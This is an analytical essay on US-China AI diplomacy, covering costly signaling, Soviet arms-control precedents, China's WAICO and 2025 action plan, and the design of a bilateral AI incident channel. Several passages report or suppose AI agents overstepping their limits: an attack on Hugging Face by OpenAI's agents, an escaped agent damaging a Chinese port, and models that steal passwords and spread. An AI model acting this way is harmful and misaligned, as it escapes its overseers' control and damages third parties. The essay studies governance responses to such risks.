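Rising states have a particular reason to misrepresent their aims. While they are relatively weak, they have to behave well whatever they want, because a stronger rival could otherwise act to stop their rise. Once they are stronger, they can do as they like. In the early 2000s China mostly cooperated with American-led institutions, but American observers could not tell whether it accepted them or was waiting until it was strong enough to challenge them. Yoder thinks this uncertainty encouraged the United States to hedge by competing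 with China.

Either country could be considered the rising state in AI. China is trying to catch up with the United States, so Washington may suspect that Chinese calls for restraint will stop once it catches up. But the United States could also become much more powerful if its lead grew, and Beijing may suspect that American assurances would last only until then. Each government could therefore see itself as vulnerable and think the other has a reason to misrepresent its intentions.

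Yoder mentions a partial remedy, in which the stronger state maintains limited opposition whatever the rising state does. A hostile state then gains less by pretending to be friendly. If Washington made clear that it would not relax its chip controls in response to any declaration, Beijing would have less reason to make an empty one. But Beijing would also have less reason to offer a real concession, unless Washington said which concessions would lead it to relax the controls. A threat to keep or tighten the controls can persuade Beijing to accept a limit only if Beijing believes that accepting it would bring relief.

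Rivals may also disagree about what an act reveals, because a state can have several motives for it. Yoder's example is China's push to control the South China Sea. China might want the resources there or to satisfy national feeling, and neither motive threatens the United States much. It might also want to control shipping routes, which would be a greater threat. Whatever its motive, China has an incentive to offer the harmless explanation. Beijing has a similar difficulty interpreting American chip controls, which could be meant to slow China's weapons programs or its whole economy. Washington has an incentive to say it is concerned only about the weapons.

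### Expensive acts do not explain themselves

The usual rule that a costly act shows commitment can fail. Sawada and colleagues consider a state that plans its signals before it knows how much it will care about a future dispute. If the state can bind itself to that plan, the signal need not be costly, because the plan gives the act its meaning. The state can choose the least costly act that others will notice and reserve it for whichever level of concern is less likely.

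Suppose a state has an 80 percent chance of turning out to be resolved, and the least costly act that others would notice costs 1. The expected cost is 0.8 if the resolved type has to perform the act but 0.2 if the unresolved type does, and others learn just as much either way. Under the second plan, performing the act signals weakness and doing nothing signals resolve. Sawada and colleagues call this a "reversal of meaning" and suggest that laws or automated systems could hold a state to such a plan.

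That model is about deterrence, but a similar rule could work for restraint. A law might require the US government to publish a notice whenever it allowed a laboratory to exceed an agreed limit. The absence of notices would then reassure officials in Beijing, but only if they knew about the law and trusted US officials to obey it.

More often, receivers misread an act because they have already decided what the sender is like. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that people tend to fit new evidence to what they already believe. When the Soviet Union announced in 1956 that it would cut its forces by 1.2 million men, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles could see the cut as threatening, just as he could a larger Soviet army. He remarked that he would rather have the men standing guard than making atomic bombs.

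Soviet officials could be just as hard to reassure. In 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons, and the United States then destroyed its stocks. Ken Alibek, who later helped run the Soviet biological weapons program, recalled after defecting that he and his colleagues had not believed it.

Suspicion can thus change how much an official thinks an act reveals, as it did for the Israelis who thought Sadat's visit might be a trick. Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Rathbun found a similar effect in survey experiments with Americans. A costly act of reassurance increased trust mainly among people who had been the least suspicious to begin with, so opinions moved further apart.

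The officials whom either government most needs to persuade are also the hardest to persuade. It can help if the government chooses an act that suspicious officials can't easily explain away. Dulles could explain the Soviet cuts of 1956 as a way to free men for other military work. That explanation would have been harder to maintain if Soviet leaders had also let American inspectors into the factories where he imagined the men were going.

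### Four Soviet acts and what became of them

Signaling theory is easier to test on governments whose real intentions later became clear. The Soviet Union is a useful example because in 1989 its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, let Eastern Europe's communist governments fall without sending in troops, which a leadership bent on expansion would hardly have done. Researchers can therefore ask whether Western officials could have recognized his intentions from his earlier acts, though hindsight makes the answer look more obvious than it was.

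In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration declined, noting that Moscow had just completed a series of tests, and dismissed the offer as propaganda. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times while the Americans went on testing, and the Soviet Union did not test again until February 1987.

The moratorium was mainly an installment cost, because Soviet weapons designers lost more with every month that passed. But the loss was small at first, and Moscow could resume testing at any time. A hostile Soviet government might also have accepted a short pause to embarrass Washington. American officials were therefore right to treat the first announcement as weak evidence, even though Gorbachev turned out to be more sincere than the moratorium could prove. They had less reason for that view after 18 months, or after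 Moscow let private American scientists set up seismic instruments near its main test site in 1986.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, the one Trump later left, was much more demanding. It banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. American inspectors gained the right to visit Soviet bases, and some lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk to monitor what came out. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

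This involved several kinds of cost at once. The destroyed missiles were a sunk cost, and the inspectors were an installment cost due to continue for up to 13 years. Inspections also tied both governments' hands by making it likely that the other side would catch a breach. The unequal numbers helped reassure the West for the reason Yoder gives. But Moscow also gained something valuable, because the treaty removed American missiles in West Germany that could have reached Soviet territory within minutes. A pragmatic but unfriendly Soviet government might have accepted that bargain. The inspections were better evidence of Soviet intentions, since Moscow had resisted them for decades and a government planning to cheat had most to fear from them.

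In December 1988, Gorbachev announced at the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by half a million troops within two years, without requiring anything from the West in return. It would also withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. A surprise attack on Western Europe would have needed these forces, and they also helped keep communist governments in power. An expansionist leadership would have given up far more by withdrawing them than one with no plans to use them.

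Skeptics could still argue that the Soviet economy was in trouble and that a hostile government might have made the same concessions to save money and recover its strength. In January 1989 Brent Scowcroft, the new US national security adviser, said on television that the Cold War was not over and that Gorbachev might be trying to make trouble within the Western alliance. The need to save money weakens the evidence, but it does not explain why Moscow would admit inspectors or give up the forces it relied on to control Eastern Europe. The political scientist Andrew Kydd has argued that such large concessions persuaded Western leaders because an aggressive Soviet Union would not have made them. Gorbachev's actions in 1989 suggest that those leaders were right to change their minds.

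The Soviet record on biological weapons was very different. Moscow signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official copies. It then built up a secret weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russian President Boris Yeltsin finally admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

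The Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspections. A government that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Soviet leaders could therefore expect almost no penalty for a breach, and they thought they had much more to gain from the weapons. A government that planned to cheat could sign as easily as one that planned to comply, so the Soviet signature should not have reassured anyone very much.

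The Soviet program to develop germs as weapons continued under Gorbachev, while American inspectors were watching the factory at Votkinsk. Western officials who concluded from the INF Treaty that Moscow was ready to accept limits on missiles were right, but they would have been wrong to assume that it was as ready to accept limits on biological weapons. A government can be willing to limit one technology but not another, especially when breaches of the second agreement are much easier to hide.

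Verifying an AI agreement is more like verifying a biological weapons agreement than a missile agreement. Inspectors could count the missiles leaving the Votkinsk plant, but a biological laboratory can use much of the same equipment for vaccines and weapons, and a data center can train commercial and military models on the same chips. Even if Washington and Beijing kept all their nuclear promises, neither could safely conclude that the other was keeping its promises about AI.

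## China's proposals for global AI governance

China's proposals should reveal more about what Beijing wants than its signatures at other countries' summits do, because a government decides what to ask for in its own proposal but can only accept or reject a host's text. Since 2023, China has published two general plans for governing AI worldwide and founded an international organization.

### From an initiative to an organization

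Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). He was speaking at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's program of building infrastructure abroad, so many of his listeners came from developing countries. China's ambassador to the UN soon sent the text to the Secretary-General (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023).

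The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, asked developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" and proposed testing systems according to their level of risk. It asked all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent about military AI. It also opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. Chinese diplomats usually use "unilateral coercive measures" to mean sanctions and export controls. Washington had tightened its chip controls the day before Xi announced the initiative. Beijing had almost certainly begun drafting it before then, but the first round of those controls was already a year old.

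China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) the same day. The White House had released its own AI plan a few days earlier (ANSI, *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance*, 2025). CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, described WAICO as a response to the Global South's call for help in closing the digital divide.

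WAICO took a year to set up. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including China, Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). Fudan University (2026) listed seven more that signed on 31 July, including Vietnam, Iran and Georgia. In November, the state news agency Xinhua put the total at 38.

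China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's text of the decision. The Russian site Klerk.ru reported that the agreement would enter into force on 26 November. Klerk.ru gave the same date for the Russian government's decree accepting the agreement, so the date may apply only to Russia. It is unclear who will lead WAICO or how large its budget will be.

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes WAICO as open to any state, with a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. Members are to train people in developing countries, match AI suppliers with buyers, and support the UN's work on AI. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of former Soviet states, also mentions harmonizing technical standards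 and supporting open-source software. Neither account mentions any power to inspect laboratories, limit models or penalize members.

In 2023, Beijing supported talks "within the United Nations framework" on an institution to govern AI, but WAICO operates outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres did not seem to object, calling it a "natural development" of Xi's initiative, as KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported. Beijing may have concluded that Washington would block any UN institution with real authority, or it may have preferred an institution based in Shanghai.

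When China became the first member to ratify, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said this showed China's sincere willingness and firm commitment to setting up the organization. It probably does show that, but a Chinese government that would never accept a limit on its laboratories would also want to found and host WAICO, because it would gain influence and customers from it.

### Going through the 2025 plan

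The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) has 13 clauses. The table shows what would happen if governments followed each one.

| Clause | Would it restrict Chinese developers? | Would it restrict others? | What would it share out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opportunities | No | No | Infrastructure and wider use of AI |
| 2. Innovation | No | Yes, if "technology barriers" include export controls | Research and technology |
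| 3. Industry | No | No | Uses of AI in factories, farms and hospitals |
| 4. Infrastructure | Slightly, through a common standard for computing power | Equally | Power, networks and data centers |
| 5. Open source | Slightly, through safety guidelines | Equally | Software and technical documents |
| 6. Data | Slightly, through privacy and bias safeguards | Equally | Data sets |
| 7. Energy | Slightly, through efficiency standards | Equally | Energy-saving methods |
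| 8. Standards | Depends on the standards | Equally | Little |
| 9. Public services | Slightly, through regular safety checks | Equally | Public data and experience |
| 10. Safety | Yes, if governments made testing compulsory | Equally | Safety research and good practice |
| 11. United Nations | No | No | Help for developing countries |
| 12. Capacity building | No, though China would bear some expense | No, with the same caveat | Laboratories, training and data |
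| 13. Dialogue | No | No | Contacts among companies and researchers |

Most of the plan is about spreading AI rather than restraining it. Beijing set no deadlines or quantities, and often asked governments only to "explore" or "encourage" something.

Clause 10, on safety, comes closest to limiting AI development. It proposes risk assessments, stricter management for riskier systems, shared information about threats, and ways to trace how people use AI services. A government that did all this thoroughly could slow its own developers. But Beijing named no level of danger at which a developer would have to stop, and no outsider who could check compliance. China already requires some of these measures at home, so following the clause might change little there.

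Clause 12 includes a more promising idea, "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". Before accepting a Chinese safety test, American officials would need to know how Chinese testers had done it, and Chinese officials would need the same information about American tests. Such an arrangement could reveal a lot, but it could also serve mainly to get Chinese products into foreign markets on the basis of Chinese tests. Beijing gave no details that would show which it intended.

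The call in clause 2 to "reduce and remove technology barriers" would restrict the United States most, since American chip controls are the best-known barrier. But the wording gives Beijing little leverage over Washington, because in clause 5 Beijing asked only for the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology, and Washington could reply that its most advanced chips are sensitive.

None of the 13 clauses applies to armed forces, so the plan would not require China's army to change anything. It no longer includes the request that major countries be prudent about military AI or the phrase about AI always remaining under human control, although it keeps "controllability" as a general aim. A reasonable explanation for the missing military language is that the UN panel and dialogue that China supports in clause 11 deal only with civilian AI.

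In July 2026, China's main economic planning agency and other departments issued a follow-up plan with a similar emphasis. Its eight areas include data, computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). The Shanghai government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) reported that the same conference produced a separate plan on AI ethics.

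### Three explanations

Beijing might have made these proposals because it worries about the risks of AI, wants to lead developing countries, or wants to weaken support for American chip controls. It could have more than one of these motives, but they lead to different predictions about what it would do next.

| What to watch | If Beijing mainly worries about risk | If it mainly wants leadership | If it mainly opposes chip controls |
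|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it recruits first | Countries with advanced laboratories | Developing countries | Countries that help to enforce the controls or suffer from them |
| What it does if Washington lifts the controls | Keeps proposing safety measures | Keeps offering aid | Loses interest |
| Whether it would limit its own best models | Yes, if rivals did too | Only if developing countries asked for it | Only in return for chips |
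| How it treats open models | Is cautious about the most capable ones | Promotes them | Promotes them |

WAICO's membership fits the leadership explanation best. Its members are mostly in Asia, Africa and Latin America, and SESEC notes that most have limited technology of their own. An organization meant to prevent accidents with the most advanced AI systems would need the United States as a member, because companies there build many of those systems. But China cannot make the United States join, and a government that wanted safety rules might start with the countries that were willing.

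There is also good evidence that the chip controls matter to Beijing. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that loosening them was among Xi's main requests when he visited Washington in September 2026. That week Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* contrasts a Chinese path of openness and development, built around WAICO, with an American one based mainly on export controls.

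Beijing's support for open models is harder to interpret. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download and alter them, and nobody can recall them. A government mainly worried about misuse might therefore hesitate to promote open source, yet Beijing has done so in both of its plans. But Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that open models make everyone safer. He told the Security Council that American models had refused to help his company defend itself against the attack by OpenAI's agents, and that it had used an open Chinese model instead. Chinese officials could sincerely hold the same view, but they also have a commercial reason to hold it, since Chinese companies compete with American ones partly by giving models away.

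The plans alone are not enough to establish which motive is strongest. A government that calls for all countries to share AI technology may want AI to be developed more widely, but it may also lack the technology and stand to gain from others sharing it.

Suppose an American official starts out thinking that Beijing's main motive is equally likely to be opposition to chip controls, a desire for leadership, or concern about risk. If a Chinese government with any of these motives would have been 90 percent likely to announce the 2023 initiative, the announcement leaves each at one third. The passage condemning "unilateral coercive measures" is slightly more informative. Say a government opposed to chip controls would be 90 percent likely to include it, one seeking leadership 70 percent likely, because many developing countries dislike sanctions, and one worried about risk 50 percent likely.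 The probability for opposition to chip controls then rises to 43 percent, leadership stays at 33, and concern about risk falls to 24, so the official still cannot rule out any of the three.

An act that suits only one motive would be far stronger evidence of Beijing's motive. Suppose Beijing invited inspectors to its largest training runs and asked for no chips in return. If 30 percent of governments mainly worried about risk would do this, but only 5 percent of governments with either of the other two motives would, the probability that Beijing is mainly worried about risk would rise from one third to 75 percent.

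Even if Washington knew Beijing's motive, it would not know whether Beijing would accept a binding limit on AI. A Chinese government that cared only about chips might accept one in exchange for them, while a government deeply worried about AI might refuse because it expected the Americans to cheat. Governments have signed many good agreements out of self-interest, though American officials sometimes treat proof of self-interest as proof of bad faith.

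In September 2026 Liu Chong, a researcher at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, proposed shared terms for AI risks and shared levels of response. His proposal would not get China more chips and offers little to countries without advanced laboratories, so it is more consistent with concern about risk than most of Beijing's official proposals are. It would also be useful, because the two-grade warning about an escaped AI system works only if both governments know what "serious" means and what response it calls for.

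A scholar's proposal does not commit Beijing, however. Liu's institute has ties to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, so officials may have approved of the idea or wanted to see how Americans would react to it. If the reaction was bad, they could say the proposal was Liu's alone. Even a government unwilling to accept limits might want shared terms, because they would help both countries handle accidents.

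### Chinese rules at home

Chinese officials sometimes have to enforce AI rules that Chinese companies dislike. Such enforcement might seem better evidence than Beijing's statements abroad, because it burdens the companies.

China's best-known AI rules are the interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must file information about its algorithm and pass a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion. It must also keep the chatbot from producing content that the Communist Party forbids. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, has traced such rules largely to the party's concern with controlling information.

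That origin makes the rules hard to dismiss as a show for foreigners. It also makes them weak evidence about limits on dangerous capabilities, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, because a party that feared dissent would regulate chatbots whether or not it feared losing control of AI.

The rules do little to slow the most advanced research either. They exempt companies and institutes that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so a laboratory can train a system of any size in private. Regulators also softened the rules before they took effect. The April 2023 draft required generated content to be true and accurate, but the final version called on companies to take effective measures to improve its accuracy.

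However, the rules show that Beijing can delay a product or remove it from the market, and that Chinese companies generally obey. If the government agreed to a cap on training runs, it would already have much of the regulatory system needed to enforce it. American officials could therefore be more confident that Beijing is able to carry out an agreement than that it is willing to make one.

China's safety standards come closer to addressing the risks that worry American researchers. In February 2024, a Chinese standards committee published requirements that developers test a model with at least 2,000 questions, many of them about political content or discrimination. The committee's broader framework on AI safety, released later that year and revised in September 2025, also covers the loss of human control and the use of AI to help make weapons. Chinese engineers are among the framework's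 main readers, so it is better evidence of official concern than a speech at the UN. But it is guidance, and a company could follow it without stopping any project.

A general AI law could have gone further. China's cabinet, the State Council, listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. That October, legislators amended the Cybersecurity Law, adding a broad article that supports AI research and better ethics rules and risk monitoring. It is unclear whether officials have returned to the idea of a separate law. The delay suggests that they did not want to burden an industry that was catching up with America's, but a government that took the subject seriously might also have wanted more time to get the law right.

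Beijing's AI safety association, by contrast, seems to be aimed at foreign audiences. Several leading Chinese universities and laboratories launched the China AI Safety and Development Association around the time of the Paris summit in February 2025. Scott Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest concluded in a study for Carnegie that its main role was to represent China in international discussions of AI safety. It includes serious researchers and gave foreign experts someone to talk to. But a government unwilling to make an agreement would also have wanted such an association, particularly when other countries were setting up AI safety institutes.

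In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance with close ties to the government. They agreed to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behavior and disclose more about their safety work. The commitments do not require them to halt a training run. Zhipu, another leading Chinese AI company, had gone further in Seoul in May 2024, when it joined Western companies in promising not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's most severe risks below a set threshold. Each company chooses its own threshold and so decides how strict its promise is.

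### The dispute over Beijing's sincerity

The strongest argument that Beijing is sincere is based on what Chinese leaders do when their audience is mainly domestic. Brian Tse, founder of the Beijing-based consultancy Concordia AI, made this argument in *Time* in August 2025. He pointed out that Xi had warned of "unprecedented" risks at a meeting of the party's leadership that April, and that the government had included AI in its national emergency plan, alongside epidemics and cyberattacks. Regulators had also removed more than 3,500 AI products from the market, and in six months China had issued more national AI standards than in the previous three years.

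Sheehan had described a similar change a year earlier. In his account, worries about extreme risks had spread from a few scientists to people close to the leadership, and the party's central committee had called in July 2024 for a system to oversee AI safety. Those scientists include Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Sheehan added that Beijing had not yet done much about these worries. His argument is persuasive partly because the party has its own reason to worry. Its leaders insist on controlling newspapers, companies and the army, so they are unlikely to be comfortable with software that nobody controls.

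Tse's figures are weaker evidence about frontier AI. The campaign that removed the 3,500 products largely targeted unregistered services and tools for faking people's faces, voices or nude images. Officials could also issue any number of standards on such matters without slowing the training of more powerful models.

The other side can point to a case in which Chinese diplomats promised restraint and gave up very little. In April 2018 they said in Geneva that China wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. Elsa Kania, an American researcher on the Chinese military, observed that on the same day China's air force published details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms. She also noted that China defined the weapons it would ban narrowly. In its position paper, a weapon counted only if, among other things, nobody could stop it once it had started.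 Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could have accepted its own ban and kept almost every system it planned to build.

The legal scholar Angela Zhang gives a different reason for doubt. She argues that China regulates AI more leniently than its strict content rules suggest, because the state wants the industry to grow, and that regulators may therefore respond too late to serious accidents. On this view, Beijing may be sincere about its fears but give them less weight than growth whenever the two conflict.

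Kania's example concerns weapons, where the United States has also resisted binding rules, and it is several years older than the current concern about losing control of AI. It is still a useful warning about definitions. If either China or the United States proposed a ban on "uncontrollable" AI, officials in the other country would need to ask which of the proposer's own systems it covered.

There is good evidence both that Chinese leaders are worried (Tse and Sheehan) and that those leaders have avoided giving up much in response (Kania and Zhang). These findings are compatible, since a government that fears an accident may fear falling behind even more. American leaders have also warned of dangers from AI while helping their companies build it faster. China's domestic record therefore suggests that Beijing is more likely to take a warning about an escaped AI system seriously than to let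 inspectors into a data center.

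## Bilateral talks and chip controls

The idea of a direct line for warnings about AI goes back at least to the Woodside meeting of November 2023. Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious there about setting up an emergency channel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). In September 2026, the two governments agreed to create one but did not explain how it would work.

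The table covers the main meetings since Woodside, apart from the one in Lima that produced the sentence on nuclear weapons.

| Meeting | What the governments put in writing about AI | What only one side claimed, or described differently |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Separate summaries, no joint text | The Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI; the Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions |
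| Beijing, May 2026 | Unclear | China later referred to an "important consensus" on AI |
| Washington, September 2026 | Matching promises of a dialogue and an incident channel | The White House said both sides would use the term "super intelligence"; China said only that it respected the American wording |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | A Chinese summary with Xi's call for human control | Trump and Bessent described "joint guardrails" and an understanding on military AI |

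### From Geneva to Miami

Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, who both worked on technology, led the American delegation to Geneva. Yang Tao, who led the Chinese side, ran the Foreign Ministry's department for North America, which suggests that Beijing saw the talks as part of its wider relationship with Washington. People who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls.

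Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". They had some reason to, since the United States had tightened its chip controls a month before Woodside, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* records. A Chinese government willing to accept limits might have complained about the controls just as loudly, so the complaints in Geneva are weak evidence of whether it was willing.

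Neither government has fully explained why no second round followed. Biden had only eight months left in office, and the poor start can't have helped. Sullivan says he urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue but that they didn't seem very interested. American indifference therefore seems to explain at least part of the gap after January 2025.

That changed in the spring of 2026, when the AI company Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that officials feared could break into banks, hospitals and government databases. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the two governments quietly discussed reviving the idea of an emergency channel. Trump was still president and still wanted to win the race, so his administration seems to have changed its mind because of what it had learned about the technology. It hadn't become friendlier to China in general. According to Axios' *Trump aims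 to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026), Trump's science adviser, Kratsios, had accused Chinese entities before the visit of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies.

In Beijing the two presidents agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). It is unclear whether they put anything about AI in writing. The Chinese site Eastmoney reported that in July a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said China wanted to carry out the leaders' important consensus on AI, but he did not say what that consensus was.

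The Washington summit in September produced the firmest text so far. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official versions, which are nearly identical. In both, the governments promise a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November", and China said "in November". Because the versions are so similar, neither government can easily deny what it agreed to.

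The two governments differed more over what to call the technology. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry said it respected the American wording but continued to write "AI", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The disagreement is harmless, but it shows how easily one government can describe a polite response as agreement. Trump said he and Xi had spent relatively little of their time on AI and had mostly discussed the new name, as VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* reported.

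The channel was closer to what Washington wanted than to China's broad plans for global governance. When a reporter asked whether Beijing had changed its position, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the UN should remain the main venue, according to Sputnik's Chinese service. Still, Beijing had accepted a narrow, practical measure while the chip controls stayed in place. Its officials had been much less forthcoming in Geneva, so their acceptance is modest evidence that they now take AI accidents more seriously.

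In Shenzhen, the governments again put very little about AI in writing. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that they would draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. The United States had not released its account when The Straits Times published *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

Trump went further in interviews, telling NBC that he and Xi both thought it would be good to have at least minimal limits on AI. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). The next day in Washington he announced "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) pointed out that nobody had explained what the guardrails would be, when the countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

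Bessent's understanding on military AI did not appear in any written statement after the talks either, as VOA noted. Yet on the same day, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin issued a declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The leaders could therefore put a principle in writing once they agreed on the words. Officials had probably been preparing the nuclear declaration for longer, so the missing AI text may mean only that they ran out of time.

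The next opportunity for talks is the G20 summit in Miami in December. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cites sources who said Washington had cut back the summit's agenda and saw it partly as a setting for the two presidents to meet. They will have to divide their attention between AI and the trade truce, which expires on 10 January. It is unclear whether the AI dialogue due on 27 November took place. If it did, a written definition of an "incident" would be a better sign of progress than another announcement about guardrails.

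### What the incident channel still lacks

The governments have agreed to set up the channel to deal with AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that they had not made clear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using it or what each would tell the other. According to VietNamNet, they had also not named the offices that would use it. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that they were still developing the channel on 12 November.

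Experts who spoke to VOA had different ideas about what should trigger a notice. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, suggested unauthorized access by an AI agent to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's standard would have required Washington to report the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, while Chan's might not have. A lower threshold would give earlier warning but also produce more notices and expose more about the companies involved.

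The choice of office matters because the staff who receive a notice have to understand it. Bessent and He Lifeng, who negotiated the channel, are mainly economic officials. Triolo thinks the channel would probably need its own technical staff, perhaps within existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. The technical staff would therefore need the means and authority to contact their president at any hour.

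Deciding what to put in the notices may be the hardest part. To help the other country, a notice might have to describe how an escaped system spreads, which passwords it has stolen and how to shut it down. Those details could also reveal how the model works or where the sender's own networks are weak. Triolo said that whether the channel survived tense periods would depend on how well the governments protected such information.

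Governments also can't report accidents they don't know about. According to Triolo, the US and China would both first need national systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. A 2025 California law requires large developers to report some of them, but the companies report to the state and usually have 15 days, which would be far too slow for a hotline.

Staffing the channel and enforcing reporting rules would be installment costs, because each government would keep paying them whatever it did later. Outsiders could check some of this spending by reading the law and the budget. A government that wanted only a summit announcement would have less reason to fund the channel's night shifts three years later, so continued spending would show that it was serious about accidents.

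It would show much less about willingness to accept limits, because a government determined to win the race would pay for the same staff. Quek's experiments are another reason for caution, because large installment costs did not clearly make a threat more believable. The reporting rules could still help in later negotiations, because a government that already knew what went wrong in its laboratories could better enforce a cap on what they trained.

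### Why a rival might report an accident

The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, offers a good precedent for honest messages between enemies. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy launched aircraft to help it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Soviet leaders why the planes were in the air. He wanted to keep Soviet commanders from thinking that the United States was joining the war, not to do Moscow a favor.

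An AI accident could create the same incentive. In an invented example, an American AI agent escapes and starts damaging the computers of a Chinese port. Chinese retaliation would do Washington 100 units of harm, and admitting the accident would do it 15, through embarrassment and lost secrets. If Washington keeps quiet and Beijing discovers the damage, the chance of retaliation is 40 percent. If Washington warns Beijing, the chance is 10 percent.

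If Beijing is certain to discover the damage, Washington expects to lose 40 by keeping quiet and 25 by giving a warning (10 from the remaining risk of retaliation, plus the 15), so it does better to report the accident. But if Beijing has only a one in four chance of discovering the damage, Washington expects to lose just 10 by keeping quiet, so it does better to hide the accident. The channel is therefore most trustworthy for accidents that the other side would probably notice anyway. Governments are less likely to use it to report a near miss inside a laboratory, although other developers might learn a lot from that.

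A government could also launch an attack on purpose and call it an accident. A notice saying that an attack was accidental would be more convincing if it arrived before the victim had found the damage and included instructions for stopping the attack, because a deliberate attacker would ruin its own attack by sending those instructions. A notice that arrived later with only an apology would be easy to fake.

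Even a well-designed channel fails if nobody answers. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Beijing said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Waiting for a better atmosphere may be reasonable in ordinary diplomacy, but an AI agent would keep spreading during the delay.

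### Many messages from Washington

Governments usually send more than one signal at a time. *Decoding Intentions* (CSET, 2023) calls this "multivalent signaling" and notes that the signals can reinforce or contradict each other. When officials and company leaders say compatible things, their commitments become more credible. Foreign officials may still misread them if they lack the context, and a government may send a costly signal without meaning to. CSET's example is the American promotion of "democratic AI", which shows a commitment to certain values but may alienate partners who don't share them and invite charges of hypocrisy.

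When one US official makes a promise and another contradicts it, officials in Beijing need to know which of them sets policy.

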